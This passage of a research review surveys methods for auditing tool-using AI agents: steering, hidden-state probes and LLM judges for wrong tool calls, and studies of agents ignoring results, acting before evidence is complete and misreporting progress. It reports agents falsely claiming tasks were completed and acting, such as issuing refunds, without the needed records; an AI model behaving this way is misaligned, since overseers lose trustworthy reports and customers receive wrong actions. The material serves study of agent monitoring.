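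Other work intervenes on smaller parts of the network. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) finds what reinforcement learning on tool calls adds to a model by using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared dictionary. It steers the model by changing features instead of whole hidden states. Even if one feature controls whether the trained model uses tools, this would not explain why it issues a refund instead of store credit. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) trains a detector that needs only a handful of neurons for each kind of mistake, and steers the model only when the detector fires. This should leave most correct calls unchanged, but the detector can fire on a correct call.

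### Corrections and random pushes

Li and Li examined how such selective steering affects individual decisions. A classifier uses the hidden state to predict which kind of mistake the model is about to make, then selects a vector meant to correct it. The models choose between calling a tool, asking for missing details, answering directly and declining, rather than between different tools, but the study's controls are just as relevant to tool vectors.

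In Phi-3.5-mini, the method spoiled 52 correct decisions and acted on 200 wrong ones. Of the wrong ones, 107 became right, 46 turned into a different mistake and 47 did not change. The same change can correct a decision, replace one mistake with another or spoil a correct decision. For example, if the steered model asks for details instead of searching for flights, this is right when the user has not named a departure city, a new mistake when no tool can answer the question, and a spoiled correct decision when the request was complete. A simple test of steering that counts only how many decisions change would treat all three as successes.

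Random vectors of the same size sometimes corrected mistakes too. Phi-3.5-mini gained 55 correct decisions with the intended vectors, compared with 14 with a random vector and 14 with the intended vectors reversed. Mistral-7B gained 12 with the intended vectors, 19 with the reversed ones, and an average of 29 with random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the intended ones. Without these comparisons, the Mistral and Llama results would have looked like successes, and a reader might have concluded that the vectors represent the mistakes they were meant to correct.

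Random pushes had almost no effect in Wu and colleagues' test, probably because its standard was harder to meet by chance. When there are only four possible actions, a model that moves away from a wrong one has three left, and one of them is right. A random push in Wu and colleagues' test had to produce one particular name out of 15, which is much less likely.

For three more models, Li and Li fixed the vectors, thresholds and strengths before looking at the test data. In all three, the intended vector beat all 59 random directions. Li and Li called a result a repair only if, among other conditions, a minimum share of the decisions that switched away from the wrong action switched to the right one. Only Qwen3-8B met all the conditions, with 38 of 52 such decisions switching to the right action. The results for the other two models were too uncertain to qualify.

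They also compared steering in Qwen3-8B with adjusting the scores of the actions at the output. Of the 58 decisions that the score adjustment changed, 37 were right, and the difference from steering could be due to chance. The intended vector was clearly better than noise, but not clearly better than adjusting the scores. In another check, the classifier's accuracy stayed about level across the middle layers while the effect of steering dropped sharply, so a layer where a decision is easy to read may be a poor place to change it.

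## Filling in arguments: traces of earlier results in the model's hidden states

After the name of a tool, the model writes its arguments. These depend partly on the name, since the steered models in Wu and colleagues' tests adapted their arguments to the new tool. If an agent calls get_user, which returns user_id=123, and then calls get_order(user_id=123), the number probably comes from the earlier result. In other calls, a value may come from the user's words, from a default in the tool's description, or from something the model learned in training, such as the currency code for Poland. The model can also calculate a value from any of these, or invent one, like the volume of 100 that Qwen3-4B set when steering made it call set_volume.

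### Searching the record for a value

An auditor can search for the value in everything that precedes the call. In the example, the search finds 123 only in the result of get_user, so the model almost certainly copied it from there, like the order number 7731 in the refund run. If the customer had also typed 123 in her first message, the search would find two possible sources, and removing either one from a rerun would probably leave the call unchanged. The auditor can instead change one of the two numbers and see which one the model uses, although the contradiction may make the model stop and ask.

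The search also fails when the model converts or rephrases a value. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cloud computing. A user asks for a database's performance from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time today. Beijing is eight hours ahead of UTC, so the correct call covers 2026-06-03T19:00Z to 2026-06-04T01:00Z. Neither time appears in the request. A search for parts of the value would match an earlier result, which mentions an event that started at 2026-06-03T19:02Z. That event shows which day it is, but the hours follow from the request. The model must also translate the user's request for a slow-log count into the metric name DB_SlowLogs.

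Some systems treat a missing source as an error. Under a grading prompt in *CAST* (2026), an argument counts as hallucinated if the grading model cannot trace it to a user message or a tool's output. Taken literally, this rule would mark every default that the user did not mention as hallucinated, and perhaps the converted times too.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, measured how often such checks reject correct values. They sorted values into five groups:

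- values in the part of the conversation that the judge can see
- values only in a part that its input leaves out
- values that match after a change of format
- values that match a default in the tool's description
- values with no match at all

They then had seven models judge the values, and set each model's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark with long tool results, the judges accepted correct values from the omitted parts 56 to 81 percentage points less often than correct values they could see. In one case, the ID of a rental car was at character 2,946 of a search result, but the judges saw only the first 1,000 characters. All four judges tested on it rejected the ID.

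A longer record solves only part of this problem. In a controlled test, Ma and colleagues hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, and all four judges tended to prefer the wrong one. When the three judges that could take the full history were given it, they almost always ranked the correct value higher. But on another benchmark, where nothing was missing and the tool's description stated the default, judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than values from the conversation. An auditor who asks a language model where an argument came from may therefore mostly learn whether the value appears in the text provided.

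### A probe for links between calls

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, looked in a model's hidden states for signs of where a tool call's arguments came from. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The 105 runs with at least two calls gave 1,129 pairs of an earlier and a later call. For each pair, a probe predicted whether the later call used the earlier call's result.

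The probe receives one hidden state from just after each call, averaged over seven layers. It joins the two vectors and applies logistic regression:

P(call i feeds call j) = σ(**w** · [**h**_i ; **h**_j] + b)

Here [**h**_i ; **h**_j] is the two hidden states joined end to end. A pair is labeled as linked if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier result reappear in the later call's arguments. In the example, 123 is too short to count by itself, but the field name user_id counts if it appears in both places. The rule as described can therefore link two calls that share a field name but no value.

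Sun and Kazakov always tested the probe on runs that it had not seen in training, and compared it with simpler classifiers.

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Order and number of the calls | 0.792 |
| Tool names and distance between the calls | 0.823 |
| Surface text, tool names and call order | 0.830 |
| Hidden states | 0.869 |

Call order alone does well because retail tasks follow a routine in which the agent finds the customer, looks up the order, and then changes or cancels it. The gain of the hidden states over surface text is small but probably real, at 0.039 with a confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.063.

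A stricter rule, which required a complete ID to reappear in an ID field, removed about a quarter of the links. The probe then scored 0.947, while call order fell to 0.658. This is a much larger gain, although Sun and Kazakov report no surface-text classifier for these labels. A program that applied the labelling rule would score 1.0, so an auditor with the full record does not need the probe for these links. The probe would be useful for links like the converted time, which a text search cannot trace, but both sets of labels omit them.

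The timing also limits what the result can show about how the model chooses an argument. The probe reads the second hidden state after the model finishes writing the later call. By then, the number 123 is in the model's input twice, and the hidden state may reflect the repetition. Reading the state just before the model writes the value would better test whether the model has already selected a source.

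The probe was even better at indirect links, where one result feeds a second call whose result feeds a third. It reached 0.986, compared with 0.823 for call order. Sun and Kazakov note, however, that these links may be easier to tell from the other pairs. Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results. On TaskBench, where a model writes its whole plan at once, hidden states predicted links no better than call order did.

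### Swapped values, emptied results and patching

If get_user returned 456, the agent should call get_order(user_id=456), and the first result would still feed the second call. A probe that detects links should then give the same output as before, but one that has learned particular numbers might not. To test this, Sun and Kazakov changed one ID in the result of each run's middle call and let the agent continue. The change in the probe's output, measured as Cohen's d (the size of an effect relative to its spread), was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. When they replaced the whole result with an empty one, leaving the agent with nothing to pass on, d was 0.87.

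Sun and Kazakov conclude that the probe's output depends on the structure of the links and not on the values. The contrast is less clear than it looks from the two numbers. Only 32 of the 120 swaps changed a field that a later call would use, so in most runs there was no reason to expect the probe's links to change. The two effects are also measured differently. For the swap, d measures whether the probe's links moved further from the links found by text matching. For the emptied result, it measures how much the probe's links differed from those in the original run. By the first measure, emptying the result had no effect either (d = 0.00).

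A second test, on 185 tasks from ComplexFuncBench, is more convincing because it replayed the same later calls in every version. Swapping a value gave d = 0.02 and emptying a result gave 0.70. However, emptying a result changes far more text than swapping an ID, and the researchers did not test a value change that large.

They also used activation patching to test whether the representation affects anything. They took 80 pairs of runs that began with the same tools but differed in one link, and copied the hidden state at the earlier call from one run into the other. At layer 57 of 64, this moved the probe's reading at the later call slightly towards the run the state came from, by 0.008 on average. The shift was in the expected direction in 87.5 per cent of the pairs. At layer 41, the average shift was in the opposite direction.

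The agent's actual next call never moved towards the first run. The same was true of Llama-3.3-70B, where the shift in the reading was larger. Patching changed a later reading of the link but not the behaviour, so the experiment does not show that this representation controls the arguments. The model may get the ID directly from the text of the earlier result, which patching one layer at one token leaves in place, or the patch may have been too weak. A more direct test would patch the hidden states at the ID itself and check whether the model writes 456 instead of 123.

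### Probes for wrong calls

Other researchers ask only whether a call is wrong, without tracing the source of its arguments. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave three models tasks such as calculating loan payments, body-mass index and discounts. They counted a call as wrong if its tool or arguments differed from a reference call. After the model wrote a call and before the harness ran it, a small neural network used the last layer's hidden states at the tool's name, the arguments and the closing bracket to predict whether the call was wrong.

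The simplest alternative asks the model three times and raises an alarm if the calls disagree. The table shows percentages.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the hidden-state classifier | 86 | 73 | 74 |
| Accuracy of asking three times | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Accuracy of never raising an alarm | 76 | 57 | 83 |
| Wrong calls caught by the classifier | 53 | 61 | 62 |
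| Wrong calls caught by asking three times | 79 | 73 | 45 |

For Qwen-7B, a monitor that approved every call would have been right more often than the classifier. Healy and colleagues write that their method catches more wrong calls than the alternatives in all three models, but they compare averages over right and wrong calls. For wrong calls alone, the claim holds only for Qwen-7B. The comparison is also uncertain because the two methods may not have judged the same calls. The figures for asking Llama three times imply that about 24 per cent of its calls were wrong, whereas 43 per cent were wrong in the classifier's results. One clear advantage of the classifier is that it needs no extra runs of the model.

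In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study on the Berkeley benchmark, with 18 models and 750 requests each. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the finished call, and analysed only models that got more than 80 per cent of the calls right. The models' errors include wrong values of the right type, which ordinary logging may miss. For most models, the AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers, and it was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion.

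Yeats and colleagues report no simpler baseline, but their accuracy figures suggest one. Qwen3-8B got about 96 per cent of its Python calls right, 60 per cent of its Java calls and 62 per cent of its JavaScript calls. Of its 84 wrong calls, 59 were in Java or JavaScript, compared with 91 of its 666 correct ones. A detector that knows only the programming language, and counts ties as half, would score

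AUROC = (59 × 575 + ½ × 59 × 91 + ½ × 25 × 575) / (84 × 666) ≈ 0.78

where 575 is the number of correct Python calls and 25 the number of wrong ones. The programming language is easy to recognize from the prompt, so the probes may owe much of their score to it.

The probes would also raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90 per cent of the wrong calls, the probes for the 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34 per cent of the correct ones, and those for the smaller models flagged 50 to 60 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, a probe for one of the larger models would flag 90 of them, along with about 306 correct calls.

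### Predictions before the value

Yu and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state just before the model writes each argument value. Their benchmark, ParamBench, contains 1,022 calls to 81 cloud-network APIs. The model is given the right tool and only has to fill in the arguments. The probe predicted whether a value would be correct with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the log-probability the model assigned to the value's tokens.

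The probe reads the hidden state before the model generates the value, so it would give the same score to two different values sampled from that point. Like the probes for tool need, it may only be detecting hard cases, such as deeply nested filters. Comparing the probe with log-probability does not rule this out.

Yu and colleagues also used the probe to choose training examples. They first fine-tuned a model on a small set of correct calls and let it answer further requests. They then trained the original model on the correct calls and the answers that the probe scored highly. Averaged over five models and seven benchmarks, the share of calls with every argument right rose from 19.7 to 59.6 per cent. Most of this gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, which alone reached 51.6 per cent. Keeping all the model's answers gave 53.9 per cent, and choosing them by log-probability instead of by the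 probe gave only 44.2.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, found no advantage for a probe that reads the hidden state before the call. They tested three models on simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Under normal conditions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for the entropy of the call's tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The differences were not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours entropy, because entropy is calculated from the finished call.

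A company that adds tools to its agent also needs to know whether the probe works for tools absent from the probe's training data. Healy and colleagues leave this to future work. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on some kinds of error and tested them on others, and got an AUROC above 0.75 for many models, but they did not hold out any tools. If several kinds of error are more common in Java, detecting the programming language would help a probe on that test too.

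Yu and colleagues provide better evidence, because the 24 APIs in their test set do not appear in the training set. The untuned base version of Qwen3-14B got 28.3 per cent of these calls right. Sampling several calls and picking the one with the best probe score raised this by 6.1 percentage points, while picking by log-probability lowered it. The probe therefore works to some extent for new tools in the same field. On NESTFUL, a benchmark of chained calls, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B, so Yu and colleagues train a new probe for each field.

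### What a schema can check

Before a call runs, ordinary software can compare it with the tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments. This shows whether a required argument is missing, whether an amount is a number, and whether a currency is on the permitted list. The check needs no access to the model and always gives the same answer. But when Yu and colleagues examined the failed calls of seven leading models, only 2.1 per cent broke the schema. The rest were correctly formatted but contained a wrong value. In the refund run, a schema check would accept either 7790 or 7731 as the order number.

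Software can also check the values against the outside world, as *StateMirror* (2026) does for coding agents. It checks whether the named test exists before a test command runs, and whether the line number lies within the open file before an edit. The shop could check that an order exists and belongs to the customer who is complaining. This would catch an invented order number, but 7731 and 7790 would both pass because she placed both orders. The check can't show why the model picked one of them.

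The model could also tag each value with its source. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training data, requires such a tag for every argument. The tag marks the value as part of the initial state, an earlier result, an earlier user message, newly created or a fallback. Tags for earlier results also include the turn and field, so software can compare the values and catch a false tag, such as one that attributes user_id=123 to a get_user call that returned 124. But if 123 appears in both the get_user result and the customer's message, a tag for either source will pass the check, whichever one the network used.

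## Interpreting results: agents that compute the right value and answer with another

In the refund run, the model chose the right tool and arguments, but its message to the customer would still be wrong if "accepted" meant only that the request awaited review. Such an error is hard to isolate in a record because a wrong answer can also come from a bad call earlier in the run or from a result that the model never read.

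Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found a way to separate these causes. They gave agents PHREEQC, a deterministic program that simulates chemical reactions in water. Because the same input file always produces the same output, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations that the agents had requested and see what each agent had computed, regardless of what it answered.

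The test has 158 multiple-choice questions, each describing a simulation and asking for one quantity from it. Most answers are numbers, and the wrong options typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so a good estimate is not enough. The agent has at most 24 steps, in which it can write, read and list files and run PHREEQC.

PHREEQC's reports can be very long. In one version of the test, the harness puts up to 100,000 characters of the report into the prompt. In another, it saves the report to a file and gives the model only a table of contents with line numbers. Many commercial harnesses also save long results to files, which keeps them out of the prompt much as a script does.

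### One result in two files

Question 121 asks for the pH of pure water after a first addition of sulphuric acid. The options are 2.750 (A), 2.751 (B), 2.748 (C) and 2.745 (D), and the correct answer is B.

GPT-5.1 wrote an input file for the simulation and added a few lines that make PHREEQC copy the pH to a second file, sel.out. It ran the simulation, and the tool returned a list of the new files and a table of contents for the report. The report was just under 7,000 bytes, and sel.out was 315 bytes. The model opened sel.out, found a pH of 2.75065, and answered A. It never opened the report, where line 120 gives the pH as 2.751. When the harness put the report into the prompt, the same model answered B.

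In a typical case of this kind, both files contain the same result, and the agent wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750". It rounds to 2.751, but the model cut off the last two digits instead. Anyone who reads the record can confirm this error with arithmetic, although most of the reasons stated in an agent's record cannot be checked this way.

### Computed, seen and used

For the 137 questions with numeric answers, Zhang and colleagues ask whether one of the agent's simulations printed the right value, whether that value then reached the model, and whether the model then chose the right option. Software answers all three by comparing numbers, with no human or language model as a judge. Accuracy can then be written as

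accuracy = p × s × c + u

Here p is the share of runs that computed the right value, s is the share of those in which the model saw it, and c is the share of those in which the model also answered correctly. u is the share of all runs that were correct even though the model didn't see the value, mostly because it guessed or picked the nearest option. In question 121, GPT-5.1 computed the right value and saw it (as 2.75065), but did not answer with it.

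The rates for GPT-5.2 come from one run through the questions with the report in the prompt and three with the table of contents.

| | Report in the prompt | Table of contents |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value (p) | 0.650 | 0.625 |
| Saw it, if computed (s) | 0.966 | 0.907 |
| Answered with it, if seen (c) | 0.953 | 0.824 |
| Product | 0.598 | 0.467 |

The product falls by 13 percentage points. Accuracy on these questions fell slightly less, by 11.4 points, because a few more answers were correct without the value in view. If c had stayed at 0.953, the product with the table of contents would have been

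0.625 × 0.907 × 0.953 ≈ 0.540

so the last stage accounts for about 7 of the 13 points. GPT-5.2 computed the right value almost as often as before, but answered with it less often. For GPT-5.1, the losses from not seeing the value and from not using it were about equal, at just over four points each.

The software can be wrong when the right number happens to appear as the value of something else, such as the pH at a later step. The researchers read 58 numeric runs by hand and agreed with the software on 52. Five of the six disagreements came from this error. The main results also held for the 93 questions whose right value appears only once in the reference report.

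Most of the loss comes from runs where the model answered from its own file. The table shows how often this happened when the model received only a table of contents. The last column covers runs where the value the model saw rounds to the right option but truncates to a wrong one.

| Model | No part of the report reached it (%) | Opened its own file (%) | Chose the cut-off value |
|---|---|---|---|
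| GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 86.7 | 26 of 35 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0 | 67.5 | 19 of 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8 | 61.0 | 15 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5 | 62.9 | 1 of 35 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened its own files about as often as GPT-5.4, but it usually read the report too and rounded correctly, so opening the files is not a mistake in itself. Having the report did not always lead the GPT models to the right answer. In 12 runs, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 had both the report's figure and a longer, potentially misleading number, and they answered correctly in only 3. Sonnet answered correctly in 32 of 33 such runs.

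An operator who looked only at final scores would have missed the problem in GPT-5.4. Its overall accuracy was the same with either kind of delivery. With the table of contents, it computed the right value more often, but it lost that advantage by answering from its own file.

### The same simulation, continued twice

The model wrote new simulations in each run of this comparison, so some of the difference between the two kinds of delivery could be chance. The prompts also differed. When the report was in the prompt, the model was told in the tool's description to read files only if necessary. With the other kind of delivery, it was told there to read them to see its results.

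Zhang and colleagues removed both problems by replaying runs. They stopped each of GPT-5.2's runs on 131 numeric questions at its first successful simulation, before the result reached the model. They then continued each run from the same history, three times with the report in the prompt and three times with the table of contents instead. Both versions had the same instructions and files, and the model could not run another simulation in either.

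The model gave 280 correct answers out of 393 (71.2 per cent) with the report in the prompt and 243 (61.8 per cent) with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 points (confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). Everything before the split was identical, so the way the result reached the model must have caused the drop.

### Which file to read and how to round

The simplest explanation for question 121 is that the model is bad at rounding. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added one of two instructions to the tool's description and to each of its results. One told the model to round to the precision of the options rather than cut off digits. The other named the report as the authoritative source and told the model to take the value from there. The table gives percentages.

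| Added instruction | GPT-5.2 skipped the report | GPT-5.2 used the value it saw | GPT-5.1 skipped the report | GPT-5.1 used the value it saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 83.5 | 48.7 | 89.3 |
| Round correctly | 55.1 | 81.5 | 45.9 | 81.8 |
| Answer from the report | 0.0 | 98.8 | 1.6 | 99.2 |

The rounding instruction did not help. Although it ruled out cutting off digits, the models still chose the truncated value in 31 of the 44 runs where truncating led to a wrong option. When told to use the report, GPT-5.2 returned to the accuracy it had with the report in the prompt. GPT-5.1 gained about eight points but stayed about five below that level.

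The successful instruction named a file, told the models not to answer from their own files, and explained that the longer values could match a wrong option, so it is unclear which part worked. But putting the report into the prompt whenever it fit, with no added instruction, had nearly the same effect. This supports the researchers' view that the choice of file matters more than skill at rounding.

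For most practical purposes, a pH of 2.750 is as good as 2.751, and it counts as an error here only because the options are so close. Counting every truncated value as correct reduced GPT-5.2's loss from 8.4 points to 2.8, but GPT-5.1's only from 10.8 to 8.5, so most of GPT-5.1's errors had other causes. In some runs, the model's own file contained a different quantity, such as the logarithm of an activity, and the model answered from that. In another run, an agent made an error that would matter to any chemist. Asked which mineral had dissolved the most, it saw that 23.333 moles of talc were present at the end and named talc, confusing the amount left with the amount dissolved.

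### Why the model preferred its own file

The record was enough to locate these failures. It shows which file the model opened, which number it found there and which number it submitted. It also shows that the report's figure never entered the model's prompt on question 121, so the model can't have compared the figures in the two files and chosen its own.

It is unclear why the model opened sel.out. The file is tiny and contains little besides the quantity in the question. The model had just chosen the file's name and contents, and training on programming tasks may have taught it to read back files that its own code produces. Any of these could explain the call. GPT-5.4 also skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions that had no answer options, and opened a file of its own every time, so the preference doesn't depend on having options that differ by one digit. Zhang and colleagues do not determine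 why the GPT models behave differently from Claude Sonnet.

Further repeated runs could narrow this down. The harness could produce the same short file in every run without the model requesting it. If GPT-5.1 still opened that file and ignored the report, its preference would not depend on having requested the file. The researchers could also make the file as long as the report and see whether the model switched. All the models in the study are closed, so outsiders could not look for the preference in hidden states. The models also ran without extended thinking or any setting for reasoning effort, and more written reasoning might change which file they read.

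### Evidence that the written reasoning does not take up

Chemical simulations are unusual because software can recompute the right value. In most work, a researcher has to judge from the record whether an agent used what it found. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, did this for agents in eight scientific fields, with tasks ranging from running molecular simulations to identifying an unknown compound from its spectra. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

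Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step of each run as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and marked which steps drew on which. On a sample of 25 runs, its labels agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In 68 per cent of the runs, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In only 26 per cent, the agent revised a belief at least once because of contrary evidence.

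In one run, the agent had to identify a molecule and retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, but it guessed without consulting the list. In another, it proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, while the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway. So an agent can recognize what a result means and still not act on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that keep querying sources they have judged useless.

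The figure of 68 per cent is harder to interpret than Zhang and colleagues' rates. It counts runs in which the pattern occurs, so one unused result may be enough for a long run to be counted. It also depends on the written reasoning. A result that the text never mentions again is labelled unused, even though it is still in the prompt and can influence every later token. In the PHREEQC runs, by contrast, a file that the model never opened could not influence its answer.

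Unused evidence was also most common in fields where the agent mainly carries out a known procedure, at 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in fields that require forming and testing hypotheses. Yet the agents did best on the procedural tasks, so much of the evidence they ignored there was probably unimportant, such as a message confirming that a step had worked. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that even a correct answer is unreliable if the agent ignored evidence against it, since nobody knows how the agent will do on a new problem. That argument is strong in the case of the molecule with the wrong signal but weak when the agent only skipped a confirmation message.

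Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that better harnesses alone cannot fix these habits. In their statistical model, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, and the choice of harness for only 1.5 per cent. In the PHREEQC study, changing the harness improved accuracy by several points. These findings are compatible because Ríos-García and colleagues did not test whether the way tool results are delivered matters. Their two harnesses differed in how the model wrote its calls, but both put the results straight into the conversation.

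### Missing and contrary evidence

Removing a piece of evidence tests more directly whether an agent relies on it. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, did this for actions with consequences, such as refunds. In their example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. An agent that looks up charge C1 and then refunds charge C2 may still refund the right amount for a real duplicate, in which case checking the final account balance would not reveal a problem. But nothing the agent read showed that C2 was a duplicate.

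SafeActBench has a hidden list of facts that the agent must establish before each action. Software checks whether each fact came from the right record and in time. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. On single-action tasks, in 37 to 67 per cent of the runs in which the agent tried to act, it did so before the evidence was complete. When an agent acted after completing the evidence, it succeeded in 93 to 100 per cent of cases in nine of the ten model-harness combinations and in 83 per cent in the tenth. These cases may involve easier tasks, since an agent is more likely to complete the evidence when it is easy to find. Still, misusing complete evidence appears to be much rarer than acting without it.

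For 43 of these tasks, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable and reran three of the models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash). The agents acted less often than before, but still acted in 66 runs, about half of the total. In 65 of those runs they had called the tool that should have returned the record, although the log does not show that they noticed the gap before acting. The expenses script similarly counted an employee without records as within the limit.

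For 22 tasks, the researchers instead changed the record so that it ruled out the action. This lowered the share of runs in which the agent acted by 55 to 70 percentage points, compared with 37 to 45 points when the record was missing in the full set of tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but the agents seem to respond more reliably to a record that forbids an action than to a missing one.

In another variation, the record was still missing, but the requester claimed that someone had checked it and found it satisfactory. Surprisingly, the agents then acted less often. DeepSeek acted in 6 of 43 runs rather than 23, GLM in 10 rather than 20, and Qwen in 6 rather than 23. The claim may have drawn attention to the missing record or resembled an attempt at manipulation. Lin and colleagues measured only behaviour, and they stress that a log shows which information was available to a model, not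 what the model relied on.

### Answers that contradict the tool's result

An agent can also call the right tool, receive the right result and then tell the user something else. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of such errors, distinguishing answers that contradict the result from answers that add unsupported details, leave out something the user needed, or offer an action for which the agent has no tool.

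To see how often each kind of error occurs naturally, the researchers had four small open-weight models write answers to 2,500 dialogues in which the tool had already returned its result. Two other language models checked the answers for errors, and GPT-4o reviewed the cases where both had found one, plus a 15 per cent sample of their disagreements. Of the 2,155 answers with errors, 14.2 per cent (about 306) contradicted the tool's result. Omissions were the most common error, at 32.7 per cent. These figures do not measure how often the models make mistakes overall, because GPT-4o did not review the remaining disagreements.

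A program that compares answers with results could catch contradictions before the user sees them. Ivanov and colleagues measured how well different detectors mark the exact words that are wrong, using the F1 score, which is 100 when a detector finds every error and raises no false alarms. For contradictions, GPT-4o scored 51 without training on the task, and a small Qwen model trained on the dataset scored 72.

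The trained model's score may not carry over to real errors, because much of the data is synthetic. To create a contradiction, the researchers usually kept a correct answer and changed the tool's result. In one example, the answer gives a colour's red value as 184, while the altered result has 95. No model misread anything here, and the two numbers are much further apart than those in question 121. A detector that compared the answer 2.750 with sel.out might accept it as a shortened form of 2.75065, while one that compared it with the report would find 2.751 and flag an error. Someone would have to specify which file the detector should use, as Zhang and colleagues had to do for the agents.

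## Deciding when to stop: agents that keep querying a source they judge useless

An agent can read every result correctly and still stop too early or too late. The record of the refund run doesn't show whether the network had ruled out a problem with order 7790 or computed nothing about it by the time the run ended.

### How a run ends

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed how 17 agent frameworks, the software packages developers use to build harnesses, end a run. In 13, the end depends on something the model generates. The most common signal is a reply without a tool call, which OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK both treat as the end. Hugging Face's smolagents instead gives the model a tool for submitting its final answer, and CAMEL searches the model's text for an agreed phrase. Three frameworks leave the decision to ordinary code, such as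 a condition the developer writes or a cap on the number of rounds. The last framework's documentation does not explain how a run normally ends. The survey covered well-known frameworks, not a random sample, so the count only indicates that relying on the model's output to end a run is common.

A reply without a tool call is ambiguous. The model may have finished, given up, written a question or only described its next step. OpenHands, a coding agent, gives any such reply the status FINISHED, which its code defines as completion of the task, even though it also has a status for stuck agents. An auditor who finds FINISHED in the log can therefore conclude only that the model wrote text without a call, not that it completed the task. In one telecom task from the same paper, a customer's connection had to reach 200 Mbps. The model called the tool that ends the run when the last measurement was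 27.5 Mbps, and the harness ended the run.

### Reports of progress

A harness could instead require the model to report its progress regularly. Wang and colleagues tested such reports on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. They told models to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. Software then replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and derived the correct label from the environment's state. Because the state is the same for the first two labels, either counted as correct before the first action.

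Of the eleven models that ran on all the tasks, four mostly left the label out. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for five of the other seven.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |

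(GPT-6 Astra always wrapped its replies in JSON, and GPT-5.6 Sol often did. The benchmark's parser rejects this format, so their figures come from a second reading without the wrapper.)

The older models mostly made mistakes in the middle of a task, usually by naming a stage they had already left. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes there, but it often reported that work remained after the environment had reached its goal. The model and the benchmark may differ on what "completed" means. The benchmark counts a repair as complete once the settings are right, whereas a careful support worker might wait for the customer to confirm that the phone works. Excluding tasks that end with a transfer to a person, GPT-6 Astra never reported completion at the 42 points where the customer had not yet confirmed the repair. The researchers identified confirmations by keywords, and they do not claim that caution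 caused the pattern.

A model's report can also change while the task stays the same. In a scripted test with one step remaining, the researchers removed the tool for that step and added a note that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent across nine models. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, which would have been true.

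Relying on such reports can end runs too soon. In another test with eight models, agents completed 40.8 per cent of the tasks under a harness that ended the run whenever a required label was missing. They completed 53.8 per cent under a harness that required no labels and handed control to the user whenever the model replied without a tool call. However, 45.5 per cent of the runs under the second harness stalled because the model wrote text when it should have acted. The two harnesses also gave the models different instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

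### A search tool that stops working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* examines the narrower decision of whether to stop querying a source after judging its results useless. Seven agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs. The agent had eight actions per question and could use each one to search the collection, look up a keyword or submit an answer.

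The researchers made the search fail by replacing a result with a paragraph from another question's collection. The search worked throughout in one version and failed throughout in another. In the rest, it failed either for only the first one, two or three results or from the third result on. An agent therefore does badly in some versions whether it always gives up at the first bad result or never gives up.

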